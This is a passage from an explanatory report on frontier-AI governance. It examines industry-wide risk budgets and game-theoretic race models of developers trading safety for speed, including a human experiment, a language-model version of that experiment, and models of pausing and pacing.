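Limiting the risk from each reactor does not limit the total risk. A hundred reactors that each just met the American standard for core damage would together have about a 1% chance of an accident each year. Two hundred would have about a 2% chance, even with every operator in compliance. Aviation's limits are set per flight-hour, so they too have to tighten as traffic grows to keep the number of accidents constant.

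Some regulators combine limits for different hazards, though not across operators. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how the US aviation regulator merged its separate limits for three hazards of a rocket launch into one. Previously, a launch could meet all three limits and still pose too much risk overall. The combined limit prevents this, but it still applies to each launch separately.

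Pollution rules provide better examples of a divided total. Under the US Clean Water Act, regulators calculate how much of a pollutant a river can take and still meet its quality standard. They divide this amount among factories, sewage works and diffuse sources such as farmland, and keep back a margin for error. The US acid rain programme capped national sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and gave their owners tradable allowances. Radiation regulators limit a person's yearly dose from all regulated sources except medical care, and set a lower limit for each site so that several sites together do not exceed the total. In all these cases, regulators divide a quantity that instruments can measure.

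AI proposals have not gone this far. *CENTRY* (2026) has a similar structure, adding separate budgets for data, hardware and models into a total risk budget, but that total covers only one AI system. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' safety frameworks usually judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to combine them into a decision about the whole model. The EU code and the AI Futures Project's monthly cap apply to each company individually and do not start from an industry total.

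Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor instead, a minimum standard that every company must meet and that outsiders can check with the same tests. This suits weakest-link risks because it raises the worst performer. It does much less for accidents. If twenty companies rather than five meet the same floor, the chance that at least one has an accident is still almost four times as high.

### Can anyone use such a limit?

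The most serious objection is that nobody can measure the probabilities. Gan notes that researchers have never measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard, so his model relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Anterola and colleagues had better data for cybercrime, but the estimate they use for yearly worldwide damage still ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set even a minimum figure. A good safety record helps less than one might expect, because even if the industry's true risk were 4.9% a year, there would be a 78% chance of five years without a catastrophe.

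Rough estimates can still settle some decisions. Suppose experts can say only that each of five independent developers has a yearly risk between 0.3% and 3%. The industry total is between 1.5% and 14%, so even the lower figure exceeds a 1% limit on the total. If the range were instead 0.05% to 0.5%, the total could be above or below the limit, and the calculation would not help much. The arithmetic is therefore more useful for showing that a set of company limits is too loose than for proving that the set is strict enough.

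Capability thresholds avoid some of the measurement problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that developers use risk estimates to set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds because they can test them more reliably. For example, a regulator might limit each of five developers to a 0.2% yearly risk of catastrophe. Its analysts might estimate that a model able to attack a company network unaided poses a 1% yearly risk if anyone can use it, and 0.1% if only vetted customers can. The regulator would then require customer vetting for any model that shows this ability in testing. The developer would have to run the test and vet its customers, but would not have to calculate a probability of catastrophe.

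Anterola and colleagues' lowest cyber floor shows what such a test might look like. A model would need stronger safeguards if it could at least sometimes complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network using a fixed amount of compute. The amount has to be fixed because models get further with more compute. GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while no model from before 2026 had done so. Auditors could repeat the test, but checking that the safeguards work would require much more access to the company.

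A capability threshold that stands in for a risk limit can go out of date without anyone noticing, because it doesn't account for the number of developers. If five companies each have a 0.2% share of a 1% limit, and five more enter the market under the same rule, the total allowed risk doubles to about 2%. To restore the original limit, a regulator would have to halve every company's share and recalculate the thresholds, even though the first five companies had changed nothing.

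New entrants complicate any allocation. A regulator could hold back some of the total for them, as the EU's carbon market does with its reserve of emission allowances, but a reserve can run out. Refusing to license more companies would protect the limit, but it would also protect the existing companies from competition. Developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction are an even harder problem. If they already pose a 0.8% yearly risk, the five domestic developers can add only about 0.2% between them, or 0.04% each. If the outsiders pose more than 1%, no domestic allocation can meet the limit.

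Equal shares can also be wasteful. Suppose two developers must together cut their yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points, and each 0.1-point cut costs the first $10 million and the second $100 million. Equal cuts would cost $110 million in total. If the first developer made the whole cut at the same rate, it would cost $20 million, and the second could pay the first to do so. Equal shares may also seem unfair, since a company with 500 million users gets the same allowance as one with 5 million, and a company could split in two to claim a second share. But shares based on past risk would reward carelessness, and shares based on public benefit would depend on unreliable estimates of that benefit.

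Trading allowances would reduce the waste, but only for risks that add up across developers, as accident risks do. A developer that bought extra allowance instead of improving its security would become an obvious target for thieves, even if its rivals had strengthened their own security to compensate. A workable scheme would probably need to hold every developer to the same minimum security and allow unequal or tradable shares only for accident risk.

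## Modelling why competitors cut safety

Developers watch their rivals when choosing how much risk to take, but the calculations for an industry-wide limit treated each developer's risk as fixed. A race model is a formal model in which competitors choose between safety and speed, and each one's choice affects the others. The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game are very simple race models with invented payoffs. More detailed models derive the payoffs from how far ahead the leader is, how much rivals mind losing to each other, and how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions. A policy meant to make developers safer would have to change at least one of these factors.

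### How a small lead limits safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

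A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI itself, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The second team therefore compares two payoffs:

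- If it overtakes, its own AI works with a probability of almost s − Δ, so its payoff is almost s − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s and gives the second team 1 − e, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e).

Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team would overtake it. The second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4, while letting the leader win would give it only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With the same lead but enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader chooses complete safety.

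No team in this model underestimates the danger or wants a disaster. The leader accepts a 60% risk because any safer choice would let the second team win, and with enmity at 0.5 a rival's success is worth only half as much to the leader as its own. If the leader chose complete safety, the second team would win with a safety level of just under 0.8. The risk to everyone else would be much smaller, but the leader's payoff would be just under 0.4, slightly less than it gets by winning with a safety level of 0.4. The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale and are not forecasts, but the formula shows that the leader chooses more safety when its lead is bigger or enmity is lower. Anything that gives teams a stake in each other's success, such as sharing profits, lowers enmity.

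### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that capability matters a lot compared with precautions, so a team gains little by skipping them. They then calculate the chance of disaster when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, when each knows only its own, and when each knows every team's. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 1.

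| Chance of disaster | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability known** | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| **Only own capability known** | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| **All capabilities known** | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Having more teams increases the risk in every column pair. When all capabilities are known, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so the leaders are usually closer when there are more teams. But more teams reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

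More surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, because each team then has to choose one safety level for every possible race. Once capabilities are public, a leader that finds it is barely ahead has to give up nearly all its precautions.

In the assurance game, published test results could persuade a developer to keep its safeguards by showing that a rival is being careful. This doesn't conflict with the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where developers learn how close a rival is to winning. A regulator might therefore want developers to publish their safeguards and keep their progress private. This would be hard to arrange, since a test for dangerous capabilities also shows how capable the model is. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

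### When unsafe conduct spreads

Real companies often copy a competitor that is doing well, and may not calculate an equilibrium. Evolutionary game theory studies this kind of behaviour. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira et al., 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever earns more. A safe developer needs a fixed number of rounds to finish and pays a small cost in each. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves s times as fast, but it loses everything with probability p_r. The first to finish wins a prize, and developers that tie split it.

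When the prize is much larger than anything developers earn along the way, the payoffs simplify. The table shows one developer's average payoff per round, scaled so that earning half the prize at the safe speed counts as 1.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival, which accounts for the 2. It reaches the prize s times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − p_r.

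Developers as a group do better if all are safe when 1 is greater than s(1 − p_r), that is, when p_r is above 1 − 1/s. Which conduct spreads depends instead on how well each does against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Adding up the rows gives 1 for safe conduct and 3s(1 − p_r) for unsafe conduct, so safe conduct spreads only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). Between these two values, developers become unsafe although they would all do better if they were all safe. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, this dilemma zone covers values of p_r from 33% to 78%.

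The zone contains both simple games. With a 60% chance of disaster, an unsafe developer's expected payoff is 1.2 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, these payoffs fall to 0.9 and 0.45, and the race becomes an assurance game. Unsafe conduct still spreads at 70%, because being safe has the higher expected payoff only for a developer that is more than 82% sure its rival will be safe too.

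With five developers instead of two, the top of the zone rises from 78% to 94%, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from all the careful ones. Retaliation doesn't help much either. Han and colleagues include developers that start safe and then copy their rival's previous move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. In this model it leaves the zone's boundaries unchanged, because an unsafe rival is already ahead after the first round and a single prize decides the race.

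When the prize is a long way off and developers care more about what they earn in each round, speed matters less, safe conduct becomes more common, and the chance of being caught matters more. In some of these slower races, developers would earn more on average if they took more risks.

### When sanctions help or harm

In the short race, sanctions help only in the dilemma zone, which covers disaster probabilities between 33% and 78% when s is 1.5. Above 78%, developers choose to be safe without sanctions. Below 33%, they earn more if everyone is unsafe, so a sanction that made them careful would reduce their average payoff. In the slower race, heavy monitoring can also reduce the average payoff.

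In a follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, safe developers can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it. This also slows the developer imposing the sanction. If the sanction is strong enough to stop the unsafe developer completely, safe conduct wins throughout the dilemma zone, even if the developer imposing it must also stop. But excessive punishment can hold back useful innovation. Rewards, which speed up safe developers, avoid this problem in several scenarios.

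To use these results, a regulator would need to know both the chance of disaster and how much faster unsafe developers are. If the chance of disaster is 40%, a sanction is useful when unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If they are twice as fast, the range of risk where sanctions help starts at 50%, so the same sanction does harm by the model's standard.

That standard is strange for catastrophic risk, however, because Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff. Even in a version they test where a disaster also harms rival developers, people outside the race don't count. With s at 1.5, skipping precautions therefore counts as good for society whenever the chance of disaster is below a third. The 1% yearly risks in the earlier industry example would be well below that threshold. Counting the harm to outsiders would lower the bottom of the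 dilemma zone, possibly almost to zero, and sanctions would help in many more cases. For frontier AI, the finding that sanctions can help is therefore more useful than the finding that they can harm.

### Spending better safety on more performance

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams can be safer if safety measures slow them down less. If a new method halves the speed that teams give up for each unit of safety, the leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. But a team's capability is fixed in that model. Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford, Allan Dafoe and several colleagues have worked on race models with a trade-off between safety and performance. If developers can choose how far to push performance, they can use a better safety method to be safer at the same performance or to increase performance at the same risk.

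An invented example shows how competition can push them towards the second. Two developers each choose a level of performance, x for the first and y for the second. The first developer's chance of winning is x/(x + y). If it wins, its chance of disaster is x/A, where A measures how good the available safety methods are. It cares only about winning without a disaster, so its payoff is:

x/(x + y) × (1 − x/A)

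With A at 30, both developers choose a performance of 10 in equilibrium, which gives a 33% chance of disaster. If a breakthrough in safety research doubled A to 60 and both stayed at 10, the risk would fall to 17%, and each would have about a 42% chance of winning safely. But a developer that moved to 15 while its rival stayed at 10 would win 60% of the time, with a 25% risk, which would raise its chance of winning safely to 45%. Its rival has the same incentive, so both would end up at 20, twice their original performance. The chance of disaster would then be 33% again, and neither developer would be better off than before the breakthrough.

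The total risk can even rise. Suppose the breakthrough prevents accidents but not misuse, and the risk of misuse grows from 2% at a performance of 10 to 4% at 20. The accident risk then stays the same while the misuse risk doubles. The breakthrough does reduce the accident risk when something other than danger limits performance. If a shortage of computing power kept both developers from going beyond 15, for example, the accident risk would fall to 25%. The improvement cancels out exactly in the original example because of the formulas used, and real developers might offset more or less of it.

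The risk depends heavily on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* analyses a trade-off model in which a disaster affects everyone, and finds that more decisive races are usually at least as dangerous as less decisive ones. In the invented example, making the race more decisive by having the chance of winning depend on the square of performance would raise the equilibrium risk from 33% to 50%. Information about rivals can either raise or lower the risk in this kind of model. Developers that learn they are close may cut safety to get ahead, but one that learns it is far behind may give up, which makes the race safer.

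*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Above a critical market size, firms in the model race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down as well. In the older model of *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that slowed down would lose its place.

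### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the evolutionary model on people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points in each round:

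| Points for the participant | Opponent chooses safe | Opponent chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Participant chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and participants who tied shared them. Only winners risked a setback, which cost them all their points from the race. Each winner's chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

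Unsafe development always earns more within a round, so its danger comes only at the end of the race. The next table shows the expected points over a whole race for participants who make the same choice in every round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both always unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Unsafe against a safe opponent** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
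| **Safe against an unsafe opponent** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the two riskier groups, these payoffs form an assurance game. But participants could change course during the race, which made restraint harder to sustain. Someone who chose unsafe once and safe in the other eight rounds would beat an always-safe opponent by half a step and, with a maximum risk of 60%, would face a less than 7% chance of a setback.

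Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would act more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but from the second round on, participants in both groups chose unsafe 56% of the time. Participants in a 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing how the first participants behaved, chose unsafe 64% of the time. Participants' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

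These small differences are a problem for the evolutionary models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with strong imitation of successful players, Fernández Domingos and Han's own model predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time in the three groups. The model matches what people did only if imitation is weak and a lot of behaviour is random. The sharp boundaries of the dilemma zone are therefore a poor guide to how people respond to a change in risk.

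Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that participants responded to each other. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had made one in the previous round. The effect was smaller in a model that accounted for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

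The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both participants had just chosen safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was no longer significant when the researchers left out participants' first choices (p = 0.113). A simpler analysis that did not separate the cases by previous choices gave an estimate slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these patterns shows cause and effect.

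Every participant had an opponent and the same incentive to win, so the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people act less safely. Testing that would require a comparison group with no rival or a smaller prize for winning. The setback also harmed only the person who took the risk, whereas the main worry about frontier AI is harm to others. And a choice made alone for a couple of pounds is very different from a decision by a company with a board, investors, lawyers and a safety team.

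### Language models in the race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers behind the human experiment, put AI language models in the same two-player game. They ran 30 races for each of seven models and compared the results with the human data. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe 56% of the time. The models varied much more:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
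|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini Flash models** | 73% to 83% |

Players differed in ways the averages do not show. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe at every level of risk. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its unsafe choices did not depend much on what its opponent had just done, unlike people's. Pham and colleagues also found that eleven common patterns of play in the first five rounds covered 87% of the players. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used two.

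The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues report a full comprehension check for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In another test, replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters changed how the model responded to different descriptions of the same game. Larger models might do better, but choices that look sensible do not show that a model has worked out their consequences.

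The instructions affected choices more than almost anything in the game itself. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive at six levels of willingness to take risks, and moving from the lowest to the highest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore get almost any result by changing the description.

The study also included races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model shows the steady increase one might expect from the theory. However, adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. The study is useful evidence about how these models respond to a written game, but it is almost no evidence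 about companies, whose decisions come from arguments between people who will face the consequences.

### One prize, costly safety and known payoffs

The models leave out how the pace of development changes over time. They also share some assumptions that matter more than their differences, the most important being that winning is worth far more than coming second. Suppose a developer takes 180 days (an invented figure) to build a model and can save three days by skipping an outside test, which is about the time Irregular's evaluations usually take. Unsafe development is then only 1.02 times as fast, yet Han and colleagues' formulas give a dilemma zone from about 2% to 67%, because a developer with even the smallest lead wins the whole prize.

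If a three-day lead instead brings 51% of the market and leaves the careful rival with 49%, the top of the dilemma zone falls from 67% to about 4%. The single prize, rather than the time saved, therefore created almost all of the pressure to skip the test. Markets in which customers can switch to a better product next month are more like this second case. A developer that expects the first very powerful AI to give its owner a lasting advantage will behave as in the single-prize case, even if that expectation is wrong.

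The models also assume that safety always slows development. Some safety work does, such as waiting for test results or vetting customers. But work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and an accident can cause a longer delay than the precautions would have. Suppose that safe development takes 90 weeks and unsafe development takes 60. If the unsafe route also has an even chance of causing a breach that takes 60 weeks to fix, it takes 90 weeks on average too. Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conduct could lengthen the race in this way, though their model leaves it out. A developer would learn more by estimating how much time each safeguard adds or saves than by using a single number for the speed advantage, because it could adopt the safeguards that save time without any agreement with rivals.

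Finally, competitors in these models know the payoffs, and participants in the human experiment could see their current risk on the screen. Frontier developers are not told their risk, and they disagree about how dangerous their work is. Suppose that unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the true chance of disaster is 85%. A developer that knows this should choose safety if it thinks its rival is at least 29% likely to do the same. A developer that believes the chance of disaster is 50% will be unsafe whatever its rival does. Good evidence about the danger could change the second developer's decision without any penalty. If the true chance were 50%, good evidence would only confirm that decision, and somebody would have to change the developer's payoffs before it would choose safety.

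## Modelling how fast competitors develop AI

In the race models so far, developers become dangerous by skipping precautions. But a developer that takes every precaution can still create danger if its AI improves faster than anyone learns to control it. A developer can also adjust its speed during the race, unlike a safety choice made once at the start. It can slow down, watch whether its rivals do the same, and speed up again if they don't. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work and institutions can catch up, depends on such responses.

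In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these remarks to suggest that each developer would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did. Three recent preprints model such choices and differ on whether greater danger would make competitors hold back.

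### How risk builds up during a race

Models of development speed usually describe danger with a hazard rate, as the earlier calculation for a monthly cap did. The cumulative hazard is the total of that rate over a period.

As an invented example, suppose that capability advances one step a month, safety knowledge advances half a step, and each step of the gap between them adds 0.4 percentage points to the monthly hazard. After 12 months of racing, capability is 6 steps ahead, the cumulative hazard is 0.144, and the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 13%. After 24 months, capability is 12 steps ahead, the cumulative hazard is 0.576, and the chance is 44%. Doubling the length of the race more than triples the risk because the monthly hazard rises as the gap widens.

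If the developers stop after 12 months instead, the systems they have already built are still 6 steps ahead of safety knowledge, which takes another 12 months to catch up. Those months add a further 0.144 to the cumulative hazard, so the risk over the two years is 25%, well below the 44% if they keep racing. The hazard is then zero, whereas developers that kept racing would start their third year with a hazard of 4.8% a month.

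Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and builds up every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A pause stops the step hazard at once, but the state hazard falls only as safety knowledge grows. If safety research achieved nothing during the pause and all the danger were state hazard, slower development would increase the total risk, because developers would spend more months at each dangerous level. The case for pacing therefore depends on what people learn in the extra time.

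### When self-interested developers slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutional readiness, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can occur only while the more capable developer is above the threshold, and the hazard may grow with the distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Until then, each developer's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

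In the simplest case, the hazard is constant above the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety advances at half the full speed of AI development. Each year of full-speed development by a developer adds 40% to its profit growth, and each year of full-speed development by its rival subtracts 20%. The developers can either race or advance only as fast as safety does.

If both slow to the speed of safety, each loses 20 percentage points of growth from its own development but regains 10 because its rival is slower too. The net loss is 10 points a year, so both prefer pacing to racing if the hazard is above 10% a year. If the leader slows while its rival keeps racing, it loses 20 points and regains none, so it gains from a brief slowdown only if the hazard is above 20% a year. In symbols, the two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

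| Yearly hazard above the safety threshold | What the developers can settle on |
|---|---|
| **Below 10%** | Racing |
| **10% to 20%** | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| **Above 20%** | Pacing, since always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the same cutoffs apply when the hazard rises with distance, if the rising hazard is replaced with a constant one that would make racing equally valuable. In their model, only the leader's capability affects the hazard, so a developer that is level or behind cannot make anyone safer by slowing down alone.

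In this model, greater danger leads developers to show restraint, but only when the danger is very high. With these numbers, developers still race forever at a hazard of 9% a year, which gives a 59% chance of disaster within ten years. The industry-wide limit in the earlier example allowed 1% a year. The cutoffs are high because developers weigh the hazard only against their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also counted society's losses.

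Faster safety progress also helps. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, developers would give up less by keeping to its pace, and the cutoffs would fall to 5% and 10%. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance, a racing equilibrium can persist even if safety advances at almost full speed.

### Too far ahead to wait

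Suppose the hazard is 15% a year, the developers discount future profits at 30% a year, and they are level with each other and with the safety threshold. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, permanent pacing is then worth five times a developer's current yearly profit, and permanent racing is worth four times. Both developers prefer pacing, and it is an equilibrium.

Developers already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and meanwhile they get no growth and still face the hazard. In this example, waiting is worthwhile for up to about a year. In that time, safety catches up with half a year of full-speed development, so developers further ahead than that will race. They face the same hazard as before and would have kept to a pause if they had started it earlier.

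A pause also requires the leader to give up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium, a developer that is behind keeps racing until it draws level, while the leader eventually slows or stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a small lead, the leader's payoff from racing immediately is 0.3448, measured relative to its initial profit. If it slows down and the rival keeps racing after catching up, its payoff is 0.3396. Their formulas give about 0.370 if the rival also slows down after catching up. Racing can therefore persist even though the leader would prefer that both developers pace, because slowing down benefits the leader only if the rival does the same.

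### A pause over two periods

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the prospect of a future race can sustain a pause. Two developers decide in each of two periods whether to race or pause. If they make the same choice, each earns 10 for that period. If only one races, it earns 16 and the other earns 4. If either races, the chance of a disaster is 20% in the first period and 50% in the second, when they can build more dangerous systems. A disaster wipes out the profits from that period and any later one. A lead lasts only one period.

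The expected payoffs in the second period are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 10, 10 | 2, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

This is an assurance game, so each developer will do whatever it expects the other to do. In the first period, racing alone brings an expected 12.8 instead of 10. If both developers plan to pause in the second period only if both paused in the first, the pause holds without outside enforcement. A developer that keeps to the plan gets 10 + 10 = 20, while one that races first gets 12.8 plus an 80% chance of reaching a second period worth 5, for an expected total of 16.8.

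If both developers instead expect racing in every period, each gets 8 + 0.8 × 5 = 12, and neither can improve on that by pausing alone. The technology and the profits are the same in both outcomes, and only the developers' expectations differ.

If the second period is less dangerous, with the same 20% chance of disaster as the first, racing is the better choice in that period whatever the rival does. A promise to pause as a reward for good behaviour is therefore no longer believable. Both developers race twice, and the total chance of disaster is 36%. The total would have been lower with the more dangerous technology if the developers had coordinated on pausing.

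Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result. If the hazard never exceeds the higher cutoff, developers can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each values it at least as much as racing. They do so by planning to race forever if either departs from the agreed pace.

### Hidden progress

The plan fails if cheating stays hidden for too long. In the two-period example, a developer that secretly races in the first period gets 12.8. If its rival finds out only after the second-period choices, both pause in that period, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8. The total of 20.8 is more than the 20 the developer would get by keeping to the plan.

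Companies often have internal models more advanced than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before a rival can see a new capability. With the yearly numbers used earlier and a hazard of 11%, their formula implies that pacing can be sustained only if the lag is less than about six months. At a hazard of 15%, the limit is about three years, and above 20% pacing can be sustained with any lag. Visibility therefore matters most when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators within companies could shorten the lag.

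Their model keeps top speed constant, but a developer with more computing power can catch up faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that growth in computing power during a pause shortens the time a secret advance needs to reach the frozen frontier, so others have less time to respond. A delay in responding that is harmless at the start of a pause could be too long a few years later.

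Learning sooner that a rival has stopped developing AI can help or do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and ends any further risk, and that each developer suspects its rival might never stop. When detection is very slow, racing forever can be an equilibrium because each developer would learn too late that the other had stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can do harm because a developer that would have stopped first now loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so it waits. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is fast enough.

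### Separating the prize from the shared hazard

Fudenberg and Koh show when a pause can last, but they do not estimate how much slower coordinated development would be. Gan estimates this slowdown in the November 2026 preprint for a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan models three developers, each of which chooses a fixed share of its computing power for research on more capable models, uses 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. A developer one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are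 tied.

The prize makes developers race because gaining a month raises one developer's chance of winning and lowers the others'. If all three gain a month, nobody's chances change. The shared hazard also encourages speed, because one developer's haste endangers all three businesses, but that developer considers only the possible loss of its own.

Gan compares these forces by asking how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before developers will accept it. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for everyone to maximise their joint value, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to make up for receiving profits later. A racing developer needs a reduction of 0.0825, because ignoring its rivals' losses adds 0.005 and the prize adds 0.075. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each force.

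| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three developers racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75.0% |
| **Each counts all the hazard it adds, but the prize remains** | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| **The prize no longer rewards speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| **Common rule with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

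The figures in the first row are assumptions. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed the 50% research share, and then adjusted the value of a head start until racing developers chose that share. The other rows are model results that depend on these assumptions and on computing power continuing to double every six months, which would multiply it almost 3,000 times over 69 months. Developers can finish with 0.06% of the computing power only because of this growth. In the last row, which may be more relevant to policy, a common rule still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

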